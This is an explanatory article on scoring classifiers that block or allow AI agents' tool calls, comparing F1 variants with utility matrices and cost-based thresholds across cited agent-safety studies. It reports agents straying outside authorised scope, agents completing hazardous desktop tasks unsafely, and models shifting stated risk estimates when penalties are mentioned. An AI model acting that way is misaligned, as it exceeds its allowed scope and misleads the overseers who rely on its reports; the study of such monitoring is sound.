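# Utility matrices and F1 as measures of classifiers that block or allow AI agents' actions

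## How does a classifier gate an agent's actions, and how is it usually scored?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, query databases, send email or make payments, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Some of these actions are irreversible. A common safeguard is a classifier, a second model that inspects each action before it runs and either blocks or allows it. The classifier acts as a gate, and it can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. These errors rarely do equal harm. For example, a wrongly allowed action could wipe a production database, while a wrongly blocked one might take up a minute of an engineer's time.

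Researchers mostly compare gates by F1, which uses a fixed formula to combine two kinds of error, blocking harmless actions and allowing harmful ones, into a single number. The alternative is a utility matrix, a table in which whoever deploys the gate assigns a value to each decision for harmful actions and for harmless ones.

### From proposed action to decision

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) describes the gating procedure for agents that do penetration testing, the authorised attacking of a client's systems to find their weak points. The agent proposes a tool call with its arguments. The software that runs the agent's tools holds the call and sends it to the gate with a standing policy, the user's request, and perhaps the agent's earlier calls and their outputs. If the gate accepts the call, the software executes it and returns the output to the agent, which proposes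 its next call. If the gate rejects the call, the agent is notified and revises it, or a person takes over. The runs in the paper's data had a median of 38.5 calls, so a single task can require dozens of decisions.

How many violations a gate catches depends heavily on the context it receives. Caldwell and colleagues used eight language models as gates. When the models received only the standing policy and the proposed call, seven of them caught almost no violations. When they also received the user's request, the eight caught between 60% and 94%. Whether scanning a server is harmful, for example, depends on whether the client said that server was off limits, and the scan command alone does not include that information.

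Designs differ in what happens after a rejection. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the gate can pass a call, block it, or return corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. The agent may retry up to a set limit, after which the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. Claude Code, a coding agent, now uses a broadly similar gate by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

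A gate often bases its decision on a score. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) trains a simple linear classifier on a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent's behaviour is unsafe. The paper applies the classifier to complete records of an agent's run, but a gate can use a score in the same way. The gate blocks an action if its score is at or above a threshold and allows it otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an action scored 0.6 is blocked and one scored 0.4 is allowed. With a threshold of 0.3, both are blocked. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful actions allowed and increase the number of harmless actions blocked. Each threshold therefore gives the gate a pair of error rates, called an operating point.

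Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 20% of actions scored 0.2 are harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking actions well. For example, halving every score of a calibrated gate keeps the actions in the same order, but about 40% of the actions now scored 0.2 are harmful.

Many gates don't output a score. The language models in *ScopeJudge* return "allow" or "deny" with a one-sentence reason, so an operator who wants a stricter gate has to change the prompt, the context or the model.

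### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and the gate blocks 80 of the 1,000. By convention, "block" is the positive class, so a true positive is a harmful action that the gate blocks.

| | Harmful (50) | Harmless (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks (80) | 40 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP), or false blocks |
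| Gate allows (920) | 10 false negatives (FN), or misses | 910 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | share of proposed actions that are harmful | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful actions allowed, FN/(TP+FN) | 10/50 = 20% |
| False-block rate | share of harmless actions blocked, FP/(FP+TN) | 40/950 = 4.2% |
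| Recall | share of harmful actions blocked, TP/(TP+FN) | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Precision | share of blocked actions that were harmful, TP/(TP+FP) | 40/80 = 0.50 |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that were right | 950/1,000 = 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of harmless actions allowed | (0.80 + 0.958)/2 = 0.88 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 80/130 = 0.62 |

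Accuracy is the weakest of these measures when harm is rare. A gate that never blocks would also be right 950 times out of 1,000, so this gate's 95% accuracy is no better than having no gate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the 50 harmful actions the same total weight as the 950 harmless ones, so a gate that never blocks scores 0.5.

F1 handles rarity differently because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. High recall alone therefore can't give a gate a good score. A gate that blocked all 1,000 actions would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, but the F1 is under 0.10.

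F1 does not count the 910 harmless actions that the gate correctly allowed. If the agent had proposed 9,000 more harmless actions and the gate had allowed them all, the false-block rate would have fallen from 4.2% to 0.4%. That would be a large improvement for anyone working with the agent, but F1 would still be 0.62.

### Three numbers that go by the name "balanced F1"

In information retrieval, where the F-measure has long been standard, "balanced" refers to the weights on precision and recall. The general form is F-beta, (1+β²)PR/(β²P+R), where P is precision, R is recall and a β above 1 favours recall. *F-Measure* (Zhang and Zhang, 2016) defines the balanced F-measure as the one that weights the two equally. This is F1, where β = 1, and it is 0.62 in the example.

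Other papers give the two classes equal weight. They compute F1 once with "harmful" as the positive class and once with "harmless", then average the two, and usually call the result macro-F1. The example gate has an F1 of 0.97 on the harmless class, because harmless actions are plentiful and it allows nearly all of them, so its macro-F1 is 0.79. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) reports that two formulas are in use under this name. The second formula averages precision and recall across the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. In the example it gives 0.81, which is only slightly higher, but the paper shows that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

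The test set itself can also be balanced, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. If half the actions in the example were harmful, and the gate kept its miss rate of 20% and its false-block rate of 4.2%, its ordinary F1 would be 0.87. Precision rises because there are fewer harmless actions to block by mistake for each harmful one the gate catches. Equal classes are common in the field's benchmarks. For example, the version of ATBench that *AgentDoG* (2026) uses has 250 safe and 250 unsafe records.

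One gate can therefore have a "balanced F1" of 0.62, 0.79 or 0.87, depending on how the term is read. These readings can also differ widely in published results. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on records of complete agent runs, 136 safe and 136 unsafe, and reports the F1 of each class and their average. One version of AgentDoG, a model trained to judge agent behaviour, scored 66.7 out of 100 on the unsafe class, 13.3 on the safe class and 40.0 on average. A classifier that always answered "unsafe" would get almost exactly the same score on the unsafe class.

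From here on, unless otherwise noted, F1 means F1 for the harmful class, with precision and recall weighted equally, calculated on the test set's existing mix of actions.

### Current practice

Much of the 2026 literature reports some form of F1 as its main result. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, summarise their system by its 22% gain in average F1. Jiao and Anderson report a macro-F1 of 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best existing open model. *RePolicy* (2026) explicitly uses the F1 of the unsafe class rather than accuracy or a two-class average, while *ToolSafe* (2026) gives accuracy, F1 and recall. Among the exceptions, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3, a widely used content-safety classifier, by its two error rates. The classifier missed 15% of one set of policy violations while blocking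 9% of harmless actions, and missed 46% of a set of injected instructions while blocking harmless actions at nearly the same rate.

In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) defend the common practice of scoring with F1 and accuracy. They consider recall more important than precision, because a miss can have severe real-world consequences while a false alarm is generally less serious. They still use F1 and accuracy for their main results, because these two metrics summarise both kinds of error compactly and because the field already uses safe/unsafe labels with standard metrics, which lets readers compare results across papers. They report precision and recall in an appendix. They also concede that binary scoring treats every type of risk alike, however severe the harm.

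This is a reasonable position for a research paper, because researchers do not know who will deploy the classifier or how much harm a miss would do there, and a shared measure is useful. But F1 is less comparable across papers than this position requires, since it changes with the share of harmful examples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded agent interactions, of which 52.7% are unsafe. A policy of always answering "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe examples, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π), or 0.69 on R-Judge. That was higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. The policy's balanced accuracy was 0.5. If only 5% of examples were unsafe, its F1 would be about 0.10, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.6 would score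 below this policy on R-Judge but far above it on that test set.

F1 also depends on how annotators label ambiguous cases. Luo and colleagues had annotators label the ambiguous records in their benchmark twice, once under a strict rule that marked doubtful cases "unsafe" and once under a lenient rule that marked them "safe". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 87 on the strict labels and 75 on the lenient ones.

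Another difficulty is that many of these benchmarks, including R-Judge and ATBench, test judgments of finished runs, while a gate has to judge a single action before it happens. A classifier that is good at judging finished runs may not be good at this. *StepGuard* (2026) found that one AgentDoG model had a higher average F1 than the general-purpose model it was built on when judging whole runs, but a lower one when judging single steps.

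Accurate verdicts on single actions may not make whole tasks much safer either. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) had models judge 324 actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer, and the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.80. They then put the best gate in front of a working agent on 45 tasks designed to contain hazards. The agent completed 17 tasks unsafely without the gate (37.8%) and 15 with it (33.3%).

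### ScopeJudge's two operating points

*ScopeJudge* avoids several of these problems. It treats each tool call as a separate example, and five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 calls from 100 runs as inside or outside the scope the user had set. Violations made up 7.7% of calls. Caldwell and colleagues chose not to add more, because that would have made precision look better than it would be in use. The rate still comes from tasks built to tempt agents out of scope, and they warn that precision and F1 will change where violations are more or less common.

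The labels also provide a human reference point. When each expert was scored against the majority of the other four, the mean F1 was 0.78, and individual scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. The best of the eight models, the open-weight GLM-5.2, reached 0.66. Other papers report figures above 0.85, but most of the gap could come from the base rate. With an assumed base rate of 50%, GLM-5.2's published error rates would give an F1 of just under 0.9.

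Caldwell and colleagues report precision and recall separately because a missed violation is carried out, while a false block sends a legitimate call to a person, who becomes less attentive if this happens often. For the same reason, they recommend two configurations instead of the one with the highest F1.

| Configuration | Recall | Precision | F1 | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1: GLM-5.2 with the full transcript | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 12.6% |
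| Cost-sensitive: GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier calls | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| High-stakes: Claude Opus 4.8 with the request only | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 18.8% |

The cost-sensitive choice has a slightly lower F1 than the full transcript and runs at about half the price. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences between the two GLM-5.2 rows may be noise. Caldwell and colleagues recommend the high-stakes choice for clients who cannot tolerate a single violation, even though it has the lowest F1 in the table.

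Switching from the cost-sensitive configuration to the high-stakes one reduces missed violations by about 26, from roughly 48 to 22, but adds about 240 false blocks, from roughly 325 to 565. F1 falls as a result. Whether the switch is worse for a particular client depends on how much a violation and a false block each harm that client, and the F1 formula includes neither amount.

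## How does a utility matrix score a gate and set its threshold?

A utility matrix shows both amounts explicitly, with a row for each decision and a column for each true state of the action. The invented example below describes a coding agent whose blocked actions go to an engineer for review. It measures value in minutes of the engineer's time, counted from the moment before the gate decides.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
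|---|---|---|
| Allow | −31 | +2 |
| Block | −1 | −1 |

An allowed harmless action saves the engineer two minutes of work, while an allowed harmful one takes 31 minutes to repair. A block takes one minute of the engineer's time whether the action is harmless or harmful, because the engineer has to look at the action to find out which it is.

The loss from a miss, H, is the gap between the two cells in the harmful column, −1 − (−31) = 30 minutes. The loss from a false block, B, is the gap in the harmless column, 2 − (−1) = 3 minutes, made up of one minute of review and the two minutes of work that the agent would have saved. The ratio r = H/B is 10, so one miss is as bad as ten false blocks.

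To score a gate, multiply each cell by the share of actions that land in it and add the results. With m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, the expected utility per action is

π[(1−m)·U(block, harmful) + m·U(allow, harmful)] + (1−π)[(1−f)·U(allow, harmless) + f·U(block, harmless)].

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the gate blocked 40 harmful actions and missed 10, and it allowed 910 harmless actions and blocked 40. Its total utility under this matrix is 1,430 minutes, or 1.43 per action. A gate without errors would score 1.85 per action. The difference of 0.42 is the expected loss from the gate's errors, πmH + (1−π)fB, of which misses account for 0.30 and false blocks for 0.12. A cost matrix records H and B directly.

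### Changes that leave every decision the same

Suppose every harmful action, blocked or not, also leads to five minutes of paperwork. Both cells in the harmful column fall by five, but the gap between them is still 30, so the gate should make the same decisions. Adding any constant to both cells in either column also leaves the decisions unchanged, as does converting minutes to dollars, which multiplies all four cells by the same number.

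Adding 1 to the harmful column, subtracting 2 from the harmless column and then dividing everything by 3 gives a simpler matrix for the example. Correct decisions are now worth 0, a false block −1 and a miss −10. The only number left to choose is r.

The main source for this theory is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan allows the whole matrix to be rescaled, or one constant to be added to every entry. That leaves two free numbers, but he shows that the threshold depends on only one quantity calculated from them. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the stronger property used here, that a constant can be added to one column alone.

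### Elkan's conditions for a sensible matrix

Elkan requires each mistake to be worse than the correct decision in the same column, so H and B must both be positive. If one of them isn't, the best policy is to ignore the gate. For example, if an engineer can undo a harmful action in half a minute but needs a minute to review a block, H is negative and the best policy is to allow every action. In a matrix with any number of decisions, a decision is never needed if another decision's row is at least as good in every column.

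All the entries must also share one baseline. Elkan recommends measuring benefits relative to the situation before the decision, because people who write down costs easily mix baselines. The paper's example is a matrix published with a German dataset of loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the lender's money unchanged whoever the applicant is. The 1 is the profit on a repaid loan, and it belongs in the "lend" row as a gain.

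This mistake does not affect who gets a loan, because the published matrix and the corrected one differ only by a constant in one column, but it does distort totals. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four types and loses 4 with a bank that has four repaid loans and gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the published matrix gives 6. A gate's operator could make the same error when comparing two months with different shares of harmful actions.

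Counting a loss twice is worse because it changes decisions. In the coding example, someone might enter −3 for blocking a harmless action because the block also loses two minutes of work, but keep the +2 for allowing it, which already counts that work. B would rise from 3 to 5, and r would fall from 10 to 6.

### From the cost ratio to a threshold

Take H and B as given for now, and let p be the probability that one particular action is harmful. In the simplified matrix, only errors cost anything:

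- Allowing the action has an expected cost of p·H.
- Blocking it has an expected cost of (1−p)·B.

Blocking is at least as good when (1−p)·B ≤ p·H. Adding p·B to both sides gives B ≤ p·(B+H), so the gate should block when

p ≥ B/(B+H) = 1/(1+r).

The formula omits the base rate because the probability for an individual action should already reflect how common harm is. The table applies the rule to three actions.

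| Cost ratio r | Threshold | 20% chance of harm | 2% chance | 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | allow | allow | allow |
| 10 | 9.1% | block | allow | allow |
| 100 | 0.99% | block | block | allow |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | block | block | block |

If allowing a harmful action is 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (r = 10), blocking an action that is probably harmless can be the right decision. For an action with a 20% chance of harm, the expected loss is equivalent to 2 false blocks if the gate allows it and 0.8 if the gate blocks it.

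The first row corresponds to accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected loss when both kinds of error are equally bad. In its survey of 2024 papers from three machine-learning conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT, while papers at the health-focused CHIL favoured AUC-ROC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

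The threshold can also differ from action to action. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these values, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it reaches about 2%. A gate could likewise have a lower threshold for commands on a production database than for edits in a scratch folder.

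A high cost ratio requires finely graded scores. At r = 1,000, the gate has to distinguish a 0.05% chance of harm from a 0.2% chance, and a judge that scores in steps of five percentage points can't do that.

### Allowing everything and blocking everything

Without a classifier, a developer can allow every action, for an average loss of πH per action, or block every action, for an average loss of (1−π)B. A gate is useful only if its average loss is lower than both. The next table compares the gate from the earlier example, which has 10 misses and 40 false blocks in 1,000 actions, with these two policies. Losses are in units of one false block.

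| Cost ratio r | The gate | Allow everything | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| 10 | 140 | 500 | 950 |
| 100 | 1,040 | 5,000 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 10,040 | 50,000 | 950 |

The gate's F1 is 0.62 in every row. At r = 1 it is no better than having no gate, at r = 10 it removes 72% of the loss expected without one, and above r = 91 it is worse than blocking everything, which means not using the agent. An operator with r = 100 would therefore do better to keep the agent off or find a better operating point. If the gate outputs a score, lowering the threshold may give a better operating point.

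Allowing everything has a higher expected utility than blocking everything when the base rate π is below 1/(1+r). This is the threshold formula with the base rate in place of the probability that a single action is harmful. If 5% of actions are harmful, blocking everything becomes the better policy once r exceeds 19.

The US standards agency NIST used this comparison to score its 2018 evaluation of speaker recognition systems, which judge whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. NIST divided each system's total penalty for errors by the penalty for always accepting or always rejecting, whichever was lower. A score of 1 means the system did no better than one that ignores the audio.

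### The formula requires calibrated scores

The formula sets a threshold for the probability of harm, but a gate compares that threshold with its own score, which matches the probability only if the gate is calibrated. Flores and colleagues prove that B/(B+H) is the best threshold for calibrated scores. A calibrated gate that uses it can't do worse on average than blocking everything or allowing everything, since those policies are equivalent to thresholds of 0 and above 1.

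This guarantee holds only if the gate's scores are calibrated. Suppose they are all half what they should be. At r = 10, an action with a 15% chance of harm gets a score of 7.5% and passes, although the gate should block it. Ling and Sheng point out that if the scores still rank actions correctly, an operator can use labelled examples to search for a good threshold instead of calculating it, although that search can also go wrong.

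Average calibration error is a poor guide to how much miscalibration harms a gate's decisions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that an error changes a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. With a threshold of 9.1%, scoring an action at 60% when its true probability is 90% does no harm, because the gate blocks it either way. Scoring an action at 6% when its true probability is 12% lets through an action that the gate should have blocked.

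*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of threshold matters. It covers models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text: a commercial model called Jev, two versions of an open model called Laya, and three sizes of another open model, Kev. In one task, the models flag phishing among 500 emails. A missed attack costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, so the matrix rule sets the threshold at 1/21, or 4.8%. Sharma and colleagues compared this rule with acting on each model's top answer, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Total costs are given per 10,000 emails.

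| Model | Top answer | Matrix rule | Saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3,200 | 4,820 | −1,620 (−3,740 to +820) |
| Laya, English | 49,240 | 3,820 | 45,420 (37,800 to 53,140) |
| Laya, typed decisions | 85,600 | 4,860 | 80,740 (71,780 to 90,000) |
| Kev 0.8B | 58,000 | 4,860 | 53,140 (44,960 to 61,380) |
| Kev 4B | 40,920 | 4,860 | 36,060 (28,940 to 43,360) |
| Kev 9B | 48,800 | 4,860 | 43,940 (36,380 to 51,940) |

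The rule greatly reduced the losses of five of the six models, but four of those five ended with exactly the loss that flagging every email would have produced, 4,860, so their probabilities added nothing. Only the English version of Laya did better, by 1,040, and flagging every email would have achieved about 98% of its reduction without any model. Flagging everything produces a low loss here partly because about half of the emails were attacks.

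The calibration problem is clearest with Jev. Its top answers missed eight attacks and raised no false alarms. The matrix rule caught all eight, but it flagged 498 of the 500 emails, 241 of them legitimate. Jev ranked the emails very well but was underconfident, so nearly all the legitimate ones scored a little above the 4.8% threshold. The interval for the change in utility includes zero, so the test detected neither a gain nor a loss from using the rule. On 3,000 fresh emails the rule again had lower utility, but the loss came from a single email template.

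The matrix rule made results clearly worse on another task, where models had to say whether a customer was angry and a miss carried six times the penalty of a false alarm. Kev 0.8B's top answers incurred a penalty of 70 per 10,000 decisions, and the matrix rule raised it to 3,560, again exactly the penalty for flagging everyone. Across the benchmark, the rule tended to help models whose top answers were poor and hurt those whose top answers were good. These results don't contradict the formula, because the scores did not meet its condition. But before relying on the rule, an operator should measure its penalty on labelled examples and compare it with the penalties for the top answers and both trivial policies.

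### Giving the costs to a judge that answers yes or no

When a judge gives no score, as in *ScopeJudge*, an operator can describe in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and let the model decide. The operator can instead ask the model for a probability of harm and apply the threshold in code.

The best evidence for describing the costs comes from medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each at three reasoning settings, on whether to send patients to an emergency department, using 1,248 written cases. Some prompts stated in ordinary language how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Separate prompts asked for the probability of an emergency without mentioning costs. Comparing the two sets of answers revealed the cost ratio implied by each model's decisions.

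GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely adjusted. When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratio varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model, so an operator who leaves the ratio out does not know what value of r the model is using.

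In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers and let the models abstain. As the penalty rose, the models mostly kept answering, even when their own stated confidence implied that abstaining would have given a higher expected score.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, looked for the source of such failures in six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability of an event given only the evidence. They then presented the same evidence with a decision to make and asked for both a probability and an action. The decisions used five pairs of error costs, described in eight ways.

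When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Larger models did hardly any better. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal sampling noise, even though the evidence was the same. Prompting the models to work through the calculation step by step cut contradictions to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but the others still made many mistakes.

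The models were also poor at detecting missing error costs. In a separate test, half of the prompts replaced at least one error cost with an irrelevant sentence. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were present in only 11% to 43% of cases. A gate built on such a model might return a confident "allow" even when its operator forgot to specify the cost of a false block.

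Fine-tuning fixed much of this. Each model trained on its own original probabilities, paired with the actions that the threshold formula implied. Combining two fine-tuned copies, one to check that both costs were present and one to make the decision, gave five of the six models their highest overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%. The fine-tuned models did well on new subjects but less well on unfamiliar ways of describing the costs, so an operator would need to test the exact wording used in deployment. The study measured whether actions followed from the models' own probabilities, and did not check whether those probabilities were right.

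Asking a model for a probability and applying the threshold in code avoids errors in the decision step, but the probability question should not mention the penalties for wrong decisions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as reviewers of software patches. Half of the patches failed an automated test. The models gave a failure probability and a decision in the same response. Between conditions, the prompt changed only in the penalties it stated, from equal penalties to a 10:1 penalty for accepting a bad patch, and in the matching threshold of 9.1%. The reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, and for three of the four models the shift was clearly larger than the ordinary variation between repeated calls. Three models also reported lower risk on average when the penalty for accepting a bad patch rose, which made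 them more likely to accept one.

With two patches per issue, one good and one bad, rejecting everything gives a loss of 1 per issue. Under the 10:1 prompt, the models' own decisions gave losses between 1.37 and 3.74. Applying the same threshold in code to the probabilities the models had given when both errors were weighted equally reduced the loss to between 1.00 and 1.13.

Kudum and colleagues also built a version in which a model estimated each patch's risk of failure without any mention of penalties. They calibrated the estimate on other patches and combined it with a second model's score. When both errors carried the same penalty, this version accepted 58% to 68% of patches and incurred a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, which was better than rejecting everything. At a 10:1 penalty ratio, it accepted no patches because none had an estimated risk below the 9.1% threshold.

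## What costs does F1 imply, and does it pick a different gate?

Each kind of error lowers F1 by some amount, and the ratio between those amounts works as a cost ratio, even though the formula contains neither H nor B. Anyone who picks the gate with the highest F1 is using that ratio, usually without knowing its value.

### The cost ratio inside F1

Suppose a test set contains K harmful actions. The gate either blocks or misses each of them, so TP = K − FN, and the formula becomes

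F1 = 2(K − FN)/(2K − FN + FP).

If F1's denominator is D and the gate's current score is F, one more false block adds 1 to D, which lowers the score by about F/D. One more miss subtracts 2 from the numerator and 1 from D, which lowers the score by about (2 − F)/D. A miss therefore lowers F1 by about (2 − F)/F times as much as a false block does.

The gate from the first example, with 10 misses and 40 false blocks, has an F1 of 0.615. At that score, F1 implies that a miss is 2.25 times as bad as a false block. An eleventh miss would lower the score to 0.605, while a forty-first false block would lower it only to 0.611. The coding agent's operator had an r of 10, more than four times the ratio that F1 implies.

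| Gate's F1 | Implied cost ratio | Threshold for that ratio, 1/(1+r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 50% |

The ratio reaches 100 only when F1 is near 0.02, and it never falls below 1. It also shrinks as the gate improves, even though a wiped database does the same damage whichever gate allowed the command.

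The ratio gives an exact test for comparing two gates on the same test set. If the first gate has an F1 of F, and each miss is weighted 2 − F and each false block F, then the second gate has a higher F1 exactly when its total weighted loss is lower than the first gate's. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) prove a general version of this in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*. They show that finding the classifier with the best F-measure is equivalent to minimising total loss under one particular pair of weights, but those weights depend on the best achievable score, which nobody knows in advance. They therefore train classifiers for a range of weight pairs and keep the one with the highest F-measure.

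The test explains why Caldwell and colleagues' high-stakes configuration has a lower F1 than their cost-sensitive one. Switching from the cost-sensitive configuration to the high-stakes one adds roughly 9 false blocks for each miss it avoids, while the cost-sensitive configuration's F1 implies a ratio of only 2.1. The switch would still benefit any client with an r above about 9.

The choice of measure can affect which of two gates is picked only if one has a lower miss rate and the other has a lower false-block rate. A gate that is lower on both scores better on F1, on balanced accuracy and under every utility matrix in which H and B are positive.

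### The F1-best threshold is half the best F1

Putting r = (2 − F)/F into the threshold formula 1/(1+r) gives F/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves directly that if a gate's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. To maximise F1, a gate whose best possible F1 is 0.6 should therefore block actions with at least a 30% chance of harm. An operator with an r of 10 should block actions with at least a 9.1% chance of harm, and the two thresholds would agree only if the gate's best F1 were 0.18.

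The proof shows that blocking the actions in a narrow band of scores raises F1 if the ratio of harmful to harmless actions in the band is at least TP/(TP+FN+FP), which equals F/(2 − F). Lipton and colleagues point out that ordinary cost-sensitive decisions use the same kind of rule, except that the ratio is compared with a constant that depends only on the costs of the two errors. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. That derivation also covers uncalibrated scores, because it requires the true chance of harm among actions at the threshold, rather than the score itself, to equal F/2.

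Under F1, the best decision about one action depends on the other actions in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of being positive. If every other item in the batch has a lower probability, the F1-best rule marks it positive. If the batch is large and all the other items have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the rule marks the same item negative. A shell command with a 10% chance of deleting the wrong files is equally dangerous in both batches, and a utility matrix would give the same decision in both.

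Maximising F1 is also a poor way to set a gate that cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose the gate gives every action a score equal to the base rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that blocking everything then maximises expected F1, however rare harm is. With a base rate of 5%, half the F1 of blocking everything is 4.8%, just under the 5% score that every action receives. An operator with an r of 10 would do better to allow everything. Lipton and colleagues found a similar problem when assigning 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. When a rare label had lost the features that predicted it, the threshold with the best F1 led the system to assign that label frequently.

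### F-beta and balanced accuracy imply other ratios

F-beta with β above 1 gives misses more weight than F1 does. The same derivation shows that one miss lowers the F-beta score (1+β²−F)/F times as much as one false block, where F is the gate's F-beta score. With β = 2, the ratio is 9 at a score of 0.5 and 5.25 at a score of 0.8.

For Fβ to treat a miss as r times as bad as a false block, β² has to be F(1+r) − 1, where F is the gate's score. The right β therefore changes whenever the gate improves, and β² equals r only for a perfect gate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the right β is about 2.4 for a gate that scores 0.6 and 2.8 for one that scores 0.8. Setting β to 10 would imply a ratio of 167 for a gate that scores 0.6. An operator who already knows r can calculate the expected loss without choosing a β.

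Under balanced accuracy, one more miss lowers the score by 1 divided by twice the number of harmful actions, and one more false block lowers it by 1 divided by twice the number of harmless ones. The implied cost ratio is therefore (1−π)/π, the number of harmless actions for each harmful one. It depends only on the base rate π, not on the quality of the gate. The ratio is 1 when half of all actions are harmful, 19 at a base rate of 5%, and 999 at 0.1%. The corresponding threshold is π, so a calibrated gate tuned for balanced accuracy blocks every action at least as risky as the average one.

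Medical researchers use Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of harmless cases passed, minus 1. It ranks classifiers in the same order as balanced accuracy. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the implied cost as one minus the prevalence. This matches the ratio above if it means a miss's share of the two costs combined, H/(H+B). Smits doubts that this number represents what a decision maker wants, and notes that when a threshold chosen with J in one population is used in another with a different prevalence, it is optimal there for a different cost ratio.

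J has a reputation for neutrality because it gives equal weight to the false positive rate and the false negative rate. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, for example, describes J as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives. But J weights individual errors equally only when the classes are the same size.

The next table applies each measure to the gate from the first example, where 5% of actions are harmful.

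| Measure | Score | False blocks that lower the score as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 1 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 2.25 |
| F-beta with β = 2 | 0.71 | 6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 19 |

None of these is the coding operator's 10.

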